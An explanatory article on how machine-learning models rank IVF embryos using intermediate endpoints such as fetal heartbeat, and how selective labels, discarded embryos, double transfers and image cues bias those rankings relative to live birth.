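# Ranking by intermediate endpoints instead of final outcomes: the evidence from embryo selection

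## Choosing an embryo, and the steps from transfer to birth

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which a laboratory fertilizes eggs outside the body and a doctor places an embryo in the uterus. Patients often have several usable embryos, so the clinic has to decide which one to transfer first, a decision called embryo selection. Embryologists, the laboratory scientists who look after the embryos, have traditionally made this decision by eye. More recently, companies and research groups have built machine-learning models that rank embryos by scoring images of them.

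Most patients want a healthy child, and rankings of embryos should be judged by that outcome. But the models that produce the rankings are mostly trained on an earlier event, such as a fetal heartbeat on an ultrasound scan a few weeks after transfer. The heartbeat is an intermediate endpoint, meaning an event on the way to the final outcome, and the model uses it as a proxy for that outcome. Designers of ranking systems in many fields make the same substitution when the result people care about comes late or goes unrecorded. Embryo selection is unusually well suited to studying this substitution, because clinics record several of the intermediate steps and researchers have tested some of the rankings in randomized trials.

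### One cycle of treatment

A cycle starts with hormone injections that bring many eggs to maturity at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, and the laboratory either mixes them with sperm or injects a single sperm into each. By the next day, an embryologist can see which eggs have fertilized normally. The embryos grow in an incubator, and around day 5 those still developing become blastocysts, which are hollow balls of cells. A clump of cells inside can form the fetus, and the outer layer can form the placenta. Most clinics transfer an embryo on day 5 or 6, according to *“Old and new” frontiers in embryo viability assessment*.

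The 1,066 patients in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024), a trial at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe, had on average about 15 eggs, of which 9 fertilized normally and 5 had become blastocysts by day 5. These averages are higher than in a typical cycle because the trial admitted only women under 42 with at least two early blastocysts. The number of blastocysts also varied widely, with a median of 4 and a high of 29.

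Doctors usually transfer a single embryo. In the United Kingdom, 84% of transfers in 2024 were of one embryo, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the yearly statistics from the country's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Twin pregnancies carry a higher risk of preterm birth and other complications, and the move to single transfers has helped cut the UK's multiple birth rate from 14.4% in 2014 to 3.2%. The laboratory freezes the other usable embryos for later. Transfers of frozen embryos now make up 48% of UK IVF cycles, and more than a third of the patients in the study by Illingworth and colleagues had a thawed embryo even at their first transfer.

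The embryos one patient has available from one egg retrieval form a cohort. If the first transfer fails, the patient can come back for the next embryo, so a ranking of the cohort sets the order of transfer. Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, points out that a patient who eventually receives every viable embryo gets the same set in any order. A better ranking then can't change the chance of a live birth from the cohort as a whole (the cumulative live birth rate), only how many transfers, miscarriages and months come before a birth.

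The argument assumes that patients continue treatment, but many don't. Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, describe dropout after one or more failed attempts, often for psychological or financial reasons, as one of the field's most significant challenges. For a patient who will stop after one failure, only the choice of the first embryo matters.

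### From transfer to birth

A transferred blastocyst must pass through a series of steps before a child is born, and a clinic can check for each step at a particular time. The last column of the table gives results for 6,491 frozen transfers from *The predictive value of fresh embryo transfer pregnancy results*, a cohort study of patients who had all had an earlier fresh transfer. The figures are totals across the study's four patient groups, scaled to 100 transfers.

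| Endpoint | What the clinic observes | When | Left of 100 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blastocyst formation | A fluid-filled cavity and two distinct cell types | Day 5 to 7 after fertilization | 100 |
| Positive hCG test | A pregnancy hormone in the blood | About 12 days after transfer | 65 |
| Implantation | A gestational sac on ultrasound | About 4 weeks after transfer | not reported |
| Clinical pregnancy | A sac or, more strictly, a fetal heartbeat | About 4 to 6 weeks after transfer | 58 |
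| Ongoing pregnancy | A pregnancy that continues at 12 weeks of gestation | About 9 weeks after transfer | not reported |
| Live birth | A baby born with signs of life | About 37 weeks after transfer, at full term | 46 |
| Healthy child | No single test | Months or years after birth | not reported |

The table lists implantation after the hormone test because researchers usually count an embryo as implanted only once a scan shows the sac. The embryo actually has to attach to the uterus before the test can turn positive.

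The largest loss came at the first step, where 35 of every 100 transfers never produced a positive pregnancy test. Another 6 or 7 tested positive but were lost before the clinic could confirm a pregnancy. Of the 3,764 clinical pregnancies, 725 ended in miscarriage and 35 were ectopic, meaning the embryo had implanted outside the uterus. That left 3,004 live births, or 80% of clinical pregnancies. National figures for the United States look similar. The *2021 National ART Summary* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports 202,121 transfers, 112,088 clinical pregnancies and 91,906 live births, so 82% of clinical pregnancies ended in a live birth.

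Most pregnancy losses after a scan seem to happen early. Of the 289 fresh transfers in *Comparison of early and fully expanded blastocysts on pregnancy and birth outcomes*, 149 led to a clinical pregnancy and 121 to an ongoing pregnancy. All 121 ongoing pregnancies ended in a live birth, but the sample is small, and later losses do occur.

These figures vary greatly with age. HFEA reports 30 births per 100 embryos transferred in 2024, but 38 for patients aged 18 to 34 and 8 for those aged 43 to 44. (The UK average is lower than the American figure partly because HFEA divides by embryos rather than transfers and leaves out donor eggs and genetically tested embryos.) The miscarriage rate also rises with age. In SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025), which covers member clinics of the US Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, the rate after a first transfer was 12.6% for patients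 under 35 and 27.6% for those over 42.

The endpoint names in the table are less exact than they look. *The presence, clarity, and consistency of definitions in pregnancy outcomes* (2025), a review of 1,425 randomized infertility trials, found that clinical pregnancy was defined at anywhere from 4 to 16 weeks of gestation, most commonly at 6 weeks. The cut-off for live birth ranged from 20 to 37 weeks. Even the strictest of these definitions does not establish that the child is healthy. The UK count of live births includes babies who die within their first month, according to HFEA's *Quality and methodology report* (2026).

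### Grading by eye

The standard way to choose among blastocysts is morphology grading, in which an embryologist scores each one by its appearance. The most widely used scheme, the Gardner system, gives each blastocyst a number and two letters. The number, from 1 to 6, records how far the blastocyst has expanded and whether it has begun to hatch from its shell. The first letter grades the inner clump of cells and the second grades the outer layer, with A the best. A 4AA is an expanded blastocyst with the top grade for both, and a 3BB is slightly less expanded and one grade lower on each letter.

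*The Istanbul consensus update* (Coticchio, Ahlström and colleagues, 2025), the field's shared guidance on assessing eggs and embryos, distinguishes grading from the later steps of ranking and selection. Grading gives an embryo a quality score, ranking puts a patient's usable embryos in order, and selection combines the ranking with other considerations to decide which embryo to transfer. Coticchio and colleagues write that embryologists in the 1980s sorted embryos into "nice, very nice, or very very nice". The criteria are now far more detailed, but the paper still describes the assessment as largely subjective.

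Embryologists often disagree when they grade embryos or choose one for transfer. In *Morphology vs morphokinetics*, two embryologists independently graded 99 blastocysts and gave the same Gardner grade to 55. Dirican describes an exercise in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one day-5 embryo for transfer in 100 cases. All ten made the same pick in only half of the cases.

In *Embryologist agreement when assessing blastocyst implantation probability* (2022), Fordham, Rosentraub and colleagues showed 36 embryologists time-lapse videos of 136 blastocysts whose outcomes were already on record, and asked them to rate each one's likelihood of implanting from 1 to 5. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Kappa fell to 0.25 for the 59 embryos of middling quality. When the researchers turned the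 ratings into yes-or-no predictions, 51.9% were correct, about the same as guessing by coin flip.

These numbers don't measure how much embryo selection could improve. When two embryologists pick different embryos, their disagreement does no harm if both embryos had the same chance of success. The study by Fordham and colleagues also used only videos of embryos with a known implantation result, so a clinic had already judged each one worth transferring. The test therefore left out the easy rejections, where an embryologist's judgment probably helps most.

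### Ranking and predicting

Predicting whether an embryo will implant is also a different task from choosing among one patient's embryos. As Maresca and colleagues put it, the clinic needs to know which embryo in the patient's cohort to transfer first, not the absolute probability of success for an embryo in the whole population.

A model can give accurate probabilities on average and still be useless for ranking a patient's embryos, or the reverse. Suppose a model ignored the images and gave every embryo the national birth rate for the patient's age group, such as 38% for a 30-year-old and 8% for a 43-year-old. Averaged over many patients, its probabilities would be about right, but it couldn't help select an embryo because all of a patient's embryos would get the same score. A model whose probabilities were all twice as high as they should be would predict badly, but it would put each patient's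 embryos in exactly the same order as the corrected probabilities would.

Researchers usually report how well a model discriminates with a number called the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that three embryos led to a birth and a model had scored them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, while three that failed had scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing every success with every failure gives nine pairs. The 0.9 beats all three failures. The 0.6 and the 0.5 each beat two and lose to the 0.7. The model has ordered seven pairs out of nine correctly, so

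AUC = (3 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

A tie would count as half a pair. A perfect model reaches 1, and random scores come out at 0.5 on average.

Although the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which seems to suit a ranking task, its pairs can include embryos from different patients. Suppose the embryos scored 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 belonged to one patient, the 0.9 to a second, and the 0.4 and 0.2 to a third. Only the first patient had both a success and a failure to choose between, and the model ranked the failure highest, so it got the only choice that mattered wrong despite an AUC of 0.78.

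The embryologists studied by Fordham and colleagues had an AUC of 0.61, somewhat better than their 51.9% accuracy suggests. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on where the researchers set the cutoff between a yes and a no. But anonymization had removed any record of how many patients the 136 embryos came from, so neither figure measures how well an embryologist would choose within a cohort. Maresca and colleagues add that comparing AUCs between studies can mislead, because studies differ in their embryos and their definitions of success.

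### Why models learn from early endpoints

A ranking model needs many labels, the recorded results attached to its training examples, and its developers want them soon. In embryo selection, as in many other fields, the final outcome is a poor source of labels. It is known late, since UK clinics have 12 months to report how a pregnancy ended and HFEA's published figures run two years behind. Some outcomes are still missing when a study closes. In *Association between single euploid embryo transfer and pregnancy outcomes*, follow-up ended in early February 2026 with the births from 42 transfers still unconfirmed. Most embryos never get a label at all. Of the 115,832 embryos in the dataset behind the model that Illingworth and colleagues tested, 14,644 had been through a transfer with a known result. A heartbeat at seven weeks is quick and fairly cheap to record, and every pregnancy that leads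 to a birth must have one.

Researchers then tend to use the proxy for evaluation as well as training. Illingworth and colleagues made clinical pregnancy the main measure of their trial because the model had been trained on it, and reported live births as a secondary result. Infertility trials were using this proxy long before AI. In the review of 1,425 infertility trials, 95.4% reported clinical pregnancy and 34.0% reported live birth.

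A model built this way can disappoint for three reasons. First, the proxy may be wrong. The model may learn to find embryos that reach a heartbeat by relying on features that have little to do with which of those pregnancies last. Second, the labels may be distorted. Results exist only for embryos that somebody chose to transfer, so the training data reflect past embryologists' habits as well as biology. Third, even with a good proxy and undistorted labels, the model may add no value because it mostly picks the embryo that an embryologist would have picked anyway, or picks a different one only when the candidates are about equally good.

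Each of these problems can produce a trial in which the model's patients do no better than anyone else's, but the remedies have little in common. Training on births instead of heartbeats would fix the problem of a wrong proxy. The training data would still leave out every embryo that no one transferred, and the change would not help a model that already agrees with the embryologist.

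## How the training labels are made, and what clinic practice puts into them

Embryologists' past habits affect the training labels because clinic staff choose which embryos to discard, which to freeze, and how many to transfer at once. Two commercial products, one using video and the other a single photograph, show how this happens.

### iDAScore: a score from a video

Vitrolife, a Swedish maker of IVF equipment, sells incubators with a built-in camera that photographs each embryo every few minutes. Its iDAScore model scores these time-lapse videos, and Illingworth and colleagues tested version 1 in their trial. *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence and time-lapse image* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The software feeds 128 frames, one for each hour from 12 to 140 hours after insemination, to a 3D convolutional network.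 A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture and learns which local patterns matter, such as edges or textures. The 3D version also slides its filters through time, so it can respond to a cell dividing or a cavity filling with fluid. A second network processes the results in time order, and a final layer turns them into a number between 0 and 1, which the software rescales to a score from 1.0 to 9.9.

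The data came from 18 clinics from 2011 to 2019. For training, Berntsen and colleagues labeled 4,337 transferred embryos as successes because a scan at seven weeks showed a heartbeat for every embryo transferred. They labeled as failures 10,307 transferred embryos that produced no heartbeat and 101,188 embryos that embryologists had discarded. They left out 23,002 embryos that were still frozen and 754 with ambiguous results.

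Version 2.0 is the newest version with a published description, by Lassen, Kragh and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection across multiple days*. It uses separate networks for embryos at day 2 or 3, and a last step adjusts the scores to match observed pregnancy rates. The dataset has 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics. Published sources don't show which version a given clinic runs in 2026. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the field's professional body in the United States, still discusses version 1 in *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) because the large trial tested that version.

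### Embryo Predict: a score from a photograph

Embryo Predict, from the American company Alife Health, scores a single still image of a blastocyst. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in May 2026, so the clearance summary describes the current version (FDA, 2026). One network standardizes the image, a second crops it around the embryo, and six more produce an image score. A logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, then combines that score with the patient's age, whether the egg came from a donor, and how many days the embryo has been in culture. The result is a number from 0 to 1, which the FDA summary describes as "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy".

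In an ordinary logistic regression the inputs simply add up on the scale of log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × image score + c × age + d × donor egg + e × culture day

Two embryos from the same patient have identical age and donor-egg terms, which cancel out when their scores are compared. The scores then differ by b times the difference in image score plus e times the difference in culture day. If Embryo Predict has this standard form, the patient's age can improve its predictions but not its rankings. Kragh and Karstoft (2021) make the same point about age inputs in general in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, and Lassen and colleagues kept age out of iDAScore for this reason. *Decoupling Implantation Prediction and Embryo Ranking in Machine Learning*, by Erlich, Saravelos and colleagues, says that clinicians rank embryos by how they look and use clinical factors to decide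 how many to transfer, while machine-learning systems usually do both with one model.

Alife collected its development data from 2015 to 2020. *Characterization of an artificial intelligence model for ranking static images of blastocyst* (Loewke, Cho and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the company's ranking model, used images of 5,923 transferred blastocysts to predict whether a fetal heartbeat would follow. It also used images of 2,614 blastocysts that clinics had not transferred because a test had found abnormal chromosomes. The cleared product is for embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable for transfer, whereas iDAScore's developers wanted a model that could score every embryo in the incubator. This difference in purpose explains much of the difference in their training data.

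### What the network estimates

Networks that learn from yes-or-no labels usually train by minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. If the label y is 1 for a heartbeat and 0 for none, and the network's output is p, the loss for one embryo is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Suppose 100 embryos in the training data look the same to the network, and 30 of them led to a heartbeat. The network has to give all 100 the same probability p, so its average loss on them is −[0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p)]. The loss is smallest where 0.3/p = 0.7/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.3. So the network learns how often embryos with this appearance are labeled positive in its training data.

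If the training data contain only transferred embryos, the frequency of heartbeats for a given image is the chance of a heartbeat given both the image and somebody's decision to transfer the embryo. A clinic choosing between embryos needs the chance of a heartbeat if it transfers this one. The two are equal when the past decision depended only on things the image shows, or on things that have no bearing on success. They differ when embryologists also relied on something relevant that the image doesn't show.

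iDAScore's first version actually used a variant called focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. With focal loss the best output for the 100 embryos is no longer exactly 0.3, but a group with a higher success rate still gets a higher score. The same goes for oversampling, where developers show the network successes more often than they occur because only about 30% of transfers succeed. Repeating the successes multiplies the odds for every kind of embryo by the same factor. Both techniques change the size of the scores and, in principle, leave the order alone.

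### Results exist only for transferred embryos

When outcomes are known only for the cases that past decision-makers chose, statisticians call them selective labels. *Pseudo contrastive labeling for predicting IVF embryo developmental potential* (Erlich, Ben-Meir and colleagues, 2022) uses data collected from four centers. Roughly 85% of the embryos in that data were never transferred, which is similar to the share in the field generally. This selection can shift a ranking in either direction.

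The way embryologists choose embryos for transfer can make a model overrate the poor-looking ones. Suppose an embryologist transfers a poor-looking blastocyst only when it has developed at a perfect pace, which a single photograph can't show. The poor-looking embryos in the training data are then better than poor-looking embryos in general, and a model trained on photographs will rate the whole type too highly. This bias should be smaller for iDAScore, which uses video and can therefore account for the pace of development.

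The order of transfer has the opposite effect, because an embryologist's second choice is usually transferred only after the first has failed. Imagine 100 patients, half of whom have a condition of the uterus that prevents any pregnancy. Each patient has two equally good embryos, which would each have a 60% chance of producing a heartbeat in a healthy uterus. The first transfer produces 30 heartbeats. The other 70 patients come back, but only 20 of them have a healthy uterus, so the second transfer produces 12 heartbeats. In the labels, the success rate is 30% for the embryologists' first choices and 17% for their second choices, although the embryos were equally good. A model trained on these labels would learn to prefer whatever made the embryologists put an embryo first. Real uterine problems rarely prevent every pregnancy, but any lasting difference between patients produces some of this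 effect. Training only on first transfers would remove it, but would also discard a lot of labels.

Age adds to the problem. Lassen and colleagues note that younger women typically have high-quality embryos transferred, while older women more often receive embryos of poor or medium quality because they have no better ones. Some older patients' embryos fail because of chromosome errors that images don't show. The network learns to associate part of that extra failure with the embryos' appearance, so it scores mediocre-looking embryos too low when comparing embryos from one patient. In Erlich and colleagues' data, the average egg age was 31.3 years for successes and 35.8 for failures. They therefore train their network only on pairs of embryos whose egg ages are within two years of each other, so that it has to find differences that age can't explain.

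A model trained only on transferred embryos also has no really bad embryos in its training data. Berntsen and colleagues found that such models gave discarded embryos scores that overlapped with those of transferred embryos, and they call the performance on unfamiliar types unpredictable. Alife has an embryologist remove the unsuitable embryos first, while Vitrolife includes discarded embryos in the training data.

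### Discarded embryos as failures

Treating a discarded embryo as a failure gives the network a label where none exists. If the developers keep the natural proportions and count every discard as a failure, the frequency that the network learns for a given appearance becomes a product:

share labeled as successes = share transferred × share of those transferred that led to a heartbeat

The second factor is about biology (with the distortions already described). The first is simply the clinic's old selection rule.

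In a hypothetical group of ten embryos, six have a smooth surface and four look grainy. Half of each kind would produce a heartbeat if transferred. The clinic's embryologists distrust grainy embryos, so they transfer all six smooth ones but only two of the grainy ones, and discard the other two.

| | Smooth | Grainy |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos | 6 | 4 |
| Would lead to a heartbeat if transferred | 3 | 2 |
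| Transferred | 6 | 2 |
| Heartbeats recorded | 3 | 1 |
| Success rate, transferred embryos only | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Success rate, discards counted as failures | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A model trained on the eight transferred embryos would correctly learn that the surface makes no difference. If the two discards were added as failures, the model would score smooth embryos twice as high as grainy ones, only because embryologists threw away half of the grainy ones. A clinic that followed this model would transfer even fewer grainy embryos and collect even less evidence that they do as well as smooth ones.

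iDAScore's developers don't use the natural proportions. For version 1, Berntsen and colleagues drew half of the training examples from successes, 10% from transferred failures and 40% from discards. Four out of five "failures" the network saw were therefore embryos that nobody had transferred. Still, discards outnumber transferred failures by almost ten to one in the raw data, so this sampling gives each discard only about 0.4 times the weight of a transferred failure. Applied to the ten embryos, it would leave the grainy ones with a little over half the odds of the smooth ones, instead of a third. In version 2.0, Lassen and colleagues drew equal numbers of discards and transferred failures.

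Berntsen and colleagues also tested whether adding the discards makes the model worse. They trained it in three ways and measured how well it separated successes from failures, first among transferred embryos and then among all embryos, with discards counted as failures.

| Training examples | AUC, transferred embryos | AUC, all embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred only, natural proportions | 0.680 | 0.903 |
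| Transferred only, successes oversampled | 0.686 | 0.907 |
| Discards included | 0.687 | 0.954 |

The developers conclude that training on discarded embryos does not worsen the model's performance on transferred ones and helps it recognize poor embryos. The experiment can't really settle this, though. The first test covers only embryos that passed the old selection rule. In the example, a network could badly undervalue grainy embryos and its score would barely change, because few grainy embryos are transferred. The second test assumes that every discarded embryo would have failed, so a model scores better if it reproduces the embryologists' decisions. Lassen and colleagues make the same assumption in one of their analyses and acknowledge that it "is not guaranteed to be correct".

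The developers have a good argument that most discards really are hopeless. They include eggs that never fertilized and embryos that stopped growing after a few divisions. The table supports this, since even the networks trained without discards ranked successes above discards and transferred failures about 90% of the time. The rankings they had learned from real pregnancies therefore mostly agreed with the embryologists' decisions. The doubtful cases are discarded blastocysts, some of which might have implanted. These made up 12,191 of Erlich and colleagues' 38,796 discards, close to a third. The group's first network, trained only on transfer results, still ranked successes above discarded blastocysts with an AUC of 0.849. So embryologists seem to be right about most of these embryos too, though the number of exceptions is unknown.

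Version 2.0 adds a step that rescales the blastocyst scores using transferred embryos only. Without it, the network's probabilities wouldn't match real pregnancy rates, because so many of the embryos it was trained on were discards. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so if training on discards has led the network to score grainy embryos too low, they will still rank near the bottom.

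Other developers are more selective about which untransferred embryos they count as failures. Loewke and colleagues counted only those with abnormal chromosomes. That label is much safer, and it comes from a laboratory test instead of an embryologist's visual judgment.

Erlich and colleagues avoid giving discarded embryos a fixed label. They first train a network on 7,799 transferred embryos with known results, then use its scores to compare pairs of embryos, including frozen, discarded and ambiguous ones. When two scores are far enough apart, they label one embryo as the better of the pair, but they never label an embryo known to have implanted as the worse one. They train a new network on these comparisons, which raises the number of usable embryos to 61,581, and repeat the procedure once. For transferred embryos at day 5, the AUC rose from 0.653 with the first network to 0.681 with the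 last. Because the comparisons come from the first network, any bias it learned from the transferred embryos can pass into the labels for all the others.

Trained models score embryos much as embryologists do. Berntsen and colleagues found that iDAScore's scores rise with an embryo's Gardner grades, although the model wasn't trained on grades, and Loewke and colleagues found that the features their model relied on largely overlap with those of manual grading. This may mean, as Berntsen and colleagues believe, that the model has learned real biology, but a model that had learned the old selection rule from discarded embryos would show the same pattern. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) reports that 70.7% of more than 10,500 blastocysts had both a good grade and a high AI score. Disagreements were uncommon. Embryos with a good grade but a low AI score still had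 a pregnancy rate of 42.8%, similar to the clinic's overall rate, so the low score doesn't seem to have indicated a much lower chance of pregnancy in those cases.

### Embryologists' grades as labels

Some models are trained on embryologists' grades instead of pregnancy results. The best-known is STORK. Embryologists at Cornell graded blastocysts as good, fair or poor, and STORK's developers trained a network to distinguish the good from the poor, leaving out the fair. According to Erlich and colleagues, the fair blastocysts made up more than 40% of the data and are the hardest to identify. STORK's AUC was 0.98 when tested against labels from a Cornell embryologist, but 0.75 against labels from embryologists at a hospital in Valencia.

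The drop suggests that the network had learned how one clinic grades. A model like this copies the old selection rule by design. Its labels don't include pregnancies, so training can't correct for grades that predict pregnancy poorly. ASRM warns that such subjective labels can introduce bias and inconsistency. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* also found only moderate agreement between embryologists, with the same kappa as Fordham and colleagues.

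Developers can reduce the noise by combining several graders. Erlich and colleagues describe one model whose labels came from a majority vote of four embryologists on whether a blastocyst was usable. Voting reduces the effect of individual differences, but any belief that all four share remains in the labels. STORK dates from 2019, and neither iDAScore nor Alife's published model learns directly from grades. Models trained on grades can still save time or make grading more consistent, since the grade is what the clinic wants to know in those uses.

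### Two embryos and one heartbeat

When a clinic transfers two embryos and the scan shows one heartbeat, no one can tell from the scan which embryo implanted. The usual rule is to label both embryos as successes if both implant and as failures if neither does, and to leave the pair out if only one does. Lassen and colleagues excluded 13,198 embryos from transfers with mixed results and kept 33,687 transferred embryos with clear results.

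Leaving out ambiguous pairs, in which only one of the two embryos implants, distorts the success rate. Suppose each embryo in 100 double transfers independently has a 30% chance of implanting. On average, both implant in 9 transfers, neither does in 49, and exactly one does in 42. Dropping the 42 leaves 18 successes and 98 failures, a success rate of 15.5%. Embryos of the same quality transferred one at a time would have a success rate of 30%. Two embryos in the same uterus tend to have the same outcome, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but leaving out ambiguous pairs still lowers the measured rate for any embryo with less than an even chance of implanting.

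Clinics have tended to transfer two embryos when they had doubts about the embryos or when the patient was older. The types of embryo that were often transferred in pairs therefore look worse in the data than they are, which again pushes the model toward the embryologists' earlier opinions. Developers could train on single transfers only. Erlich and colleagues instead keep the 2,510 ambiguous embryos and label them by comparing them with other embryos. The problem should also fade as newer data come in, because most transfers are now of a single embryo.

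### Viable embryos that fail

A heartbeat after a single transfer is good evidence that the embryo was viable. The absence of a heartbeat is weaker evidence that it was not, because a viable embryo may have failed if the patient had endometriosis, the uterine lining was not receptive that month, or the transfer went badly. Most errors in the labels are therefore viable embryos recorded as failures.

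If such failures are equally common for all embryos, they make the ranking harder to learn but don't bias it. Suppose the uterus is receptive in 70% of transfers. An embryo that would implant 80% of the time under good conditions then succeeds in 56% of transfers, and one that would implant 60% of the time succeeds in 42%. The better embryo still succeeds more often, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14, so the network needs more data to detect it. The ranking becomes biased when the outside causes are more common for some types of embryo than for others, as in the example of second transfers.

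Erlich and colleagues found that their models separated successes from failures better in older patients. They give two explanations, both of which fit the data. The first is that infertility in younger patients more often has causes outside the embryo, which makes their labels noisier. The second, which Lassen and colleagues also give, is that older patients' transfers include a wider range of embryo quality, which makes them easier to sort.

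One remedy is to remove examples whose labels look wrong. Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, train several models on the same dataset and remove the examples that the models persistently misclassify. They first tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, deliberately mislabeling 30% of each, and accuracy on clean test images rose from 63.1% to 94.7%. They then used the method in developing a commercial model for assessing embryos. *An artificial intelligence model for embryo selection in preimplantation DNA methylation screening* describes a cruder version, used for a model that reads chemical marks on an embryo's DNA instead of images. In each round, the developers assume that the failed embryo with the highest score is mislabeled and drop it.

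Anyone can look at a deleted picture of a cat or dog and confirm that its label was wrong, but nobody can do this with an embryo. A good-looking blastocyst may have failed because the uterus was unreceptive or because the embryo had a defect that doesn't show in the image. Deleting the first kind of failure corrects the data, but deleting the second kind trains the model to treat a good appearance as more reliable than it is. The comparison method of Erlich and colleagues is less drastic because it keeps the failed embryo and allows the network to rank it above other embryos that did not implant.

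### Transfer day and chromosome testing

An embryo transferred on day 5 has already become a blastocyst, but when an embryo is transferred on day 3, it is not yet known whether it can. A feature that predicts survival to day 5 may therefore matter a great deal in day-3 transfers and very little among blastocysts. If developers pool the two groups, the model can raise or lower a blastocyst's score for features that mainly predict whether an embryo will reach that stage. Lassen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that separate models for the two stages did better than a combined one, and they built version 2.0 that way.

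Embryo Predict handles only blastocysts and takes the day of culture as an input. The day of culture is the only non-image input that can change the ranking within a cohort, since a patient's embryos may reach the blastocyst stage on different days, from day 5 to day 7. Slower embryos may really be worse, but if clinics have usually kept them for later transfers, their recorded outcomes will also include more patients who had already had a failed transfer, and the model would then penalize slowness too heavily.

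Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) changes the data more sharply. The laboratory removes a few cells from the blastocyst and checks them for a wrong number of chromosomes, and the clinic then normally transfers only embryos that pass. Suppose half of the embryos with a certain appearance have abnormal chromosomes and never lead to a heartbeat, while the other half lead to one 60% of the time. The success rate for these embryos will be 30% at a clinic that doesn't test and 60% at one that does. If a model learns only from transfers, data from testing clinics will raise its score for this type of embryo, and the effect is strongest for types that often have abnormal chromosomes.

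Counting discards as failures helps in this case. If the abnormal half of the testing clinic's embryos of this type are counted as failures, its success rate for the type falls from 60% to 30%, which matches the other clinic's. Whether a discard makes a good negative label therefore depends on why the clinic discarded it. In Berntsen and colleagues' data, only 1,610 of the 101,188 discards, or 1.6%, had a recorded chromosome abnormality.

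One clinic in Lassen and colleagues' dataset used PGT-A routinely. Among the tested embryos it transferred, iDAScore 2.0 had an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than chance. Yet the model's scores separated that clinic's chromosomally normal embryos from its abnormal ones with an AUC of 0.68. Much of the model's predictive power therefore seems to come from visible signs of whether an embryo's chromosomes are normal, which add little once a laboratory has tested the chromosomes directly. This result comes from only one clinic, but it is what one would expect, and it means that a ranking that helps patients with untested embryos may do almost nothing for patients whose embryos have been tested.

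### Microscopes and pipettes

A network will use anything in the image that correlates with the label, including features outside the embryo. Loewke and colleagues found two such cues in their data: the type of microscope and the presence of a holding pipette, a thin glass tube that keeps an embryo still while an embryologist works on it.

The look of an image can reveal which microscope took it, and therefore which clinic it came from. If that clinic also has younger patients, the network can learn that embryos in images with that look tend to succeed. A pipette in the image can reveal that staff were taking cells for PGT-A, since embryologists hold a blastocyst this way during the biopsy. This could raise scores if the dataset contains only transferred embryos, because the pipette may mark an embryo that passed its chromosome test and so had a better chance than most. It could lower scores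 if the dataset also counts untransferred abnormal embryos as failures, like that of Loewke and colleagues, because the pipette could just as well mark an embryo that failed the test.

If the laboratory photographs all of a patient's embryos on the same microscope, the cue affects their scores in roughly the same way and mostly doesn't change their ranking, much as with age. The model will then look more accurate across clinics than it is at choosing among one patient's embryos. A pipette can distort the ranking more directly, because it may be visible in the pictures of some of a patient's embryos and not others. Two equally good embryos could then get different scores because of when each was photographed.

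Loewke and colleagues say they mitigated both biases. Embryo Predict now standardizes and crops each image before scoring it, which should remove some of the background, and the FDA clearance covers only images taken before biopsy. But cropping can't restore detail that the microscope never captured. The analysis predicted no benefit from the model at the one site in the 2022 study that used a low-magnification microscope. The FDA summary reports AUCs of 0.74 for patients imaged on Olympus microscopes and 0.81 for those imaged in an EmbryoScope, Vitrolife's time-lapse incubator, but the second group had only 23 patients, too few to show that the difference is real.

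All of iDAScore's videos come from Vitrolife incubators, which removes most of the variation in equipment. But a video's length shows when staff took the embryo out, which may depend on whether they meant to transfer, freeze or discard it. When training version 1, Berntsen and colleagues cut each video off at a random point between 108 and 140 hours. They list this among several ways of adding variety to the training data, but it also makes it harder for the network to use the time of removal as a cue.

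## How well early pregnancy stands in for a live birth

Even with undistorted labels, a model trained to predict a fetal heartbeat could rank the wrong embryo first, because some pregnancies with a heartbeat still end in miscarriage. How often the model does this depends on whether the embryos most likely to start a pregnancy are also the most likely to sustain it.

### Two steps to a birth

Every birth needs a pregnancy first, so an embryo's chance of a live birth is the product of two probabilities:

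P(live birth) = P(pregnancy) × P(birth given pregnancy)

Suppose embryo A has a 60% chance of starting a pregnancy, and that pregnancy would have a 75% chance of lasting. For embryo B, the chances are 55% and 90%.

A: 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

B: 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495

Even a perfect prediction of pregnancy would rank A first, and choosing A would lower the patient's chance of a birth by 4.5 percentage points. The mistake happens because B's lead in the second step (0.90/0.75 = 1.20) is larger than A's lead in the first (0.60/0.55 = 1.09). If only 80% of B's pregnancies lasted, its lead would shrink to 1.07 and A would be the right choice. So ranking by pregnancy goes wrong only when the second step favors the lower-ranked embryo, and by a larger ratio than the first step favors the other. Even if A and B were almost tied on pregnancy, B's chance of a birth could be at most 20% higher than A's, which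 is its lead in the second step.

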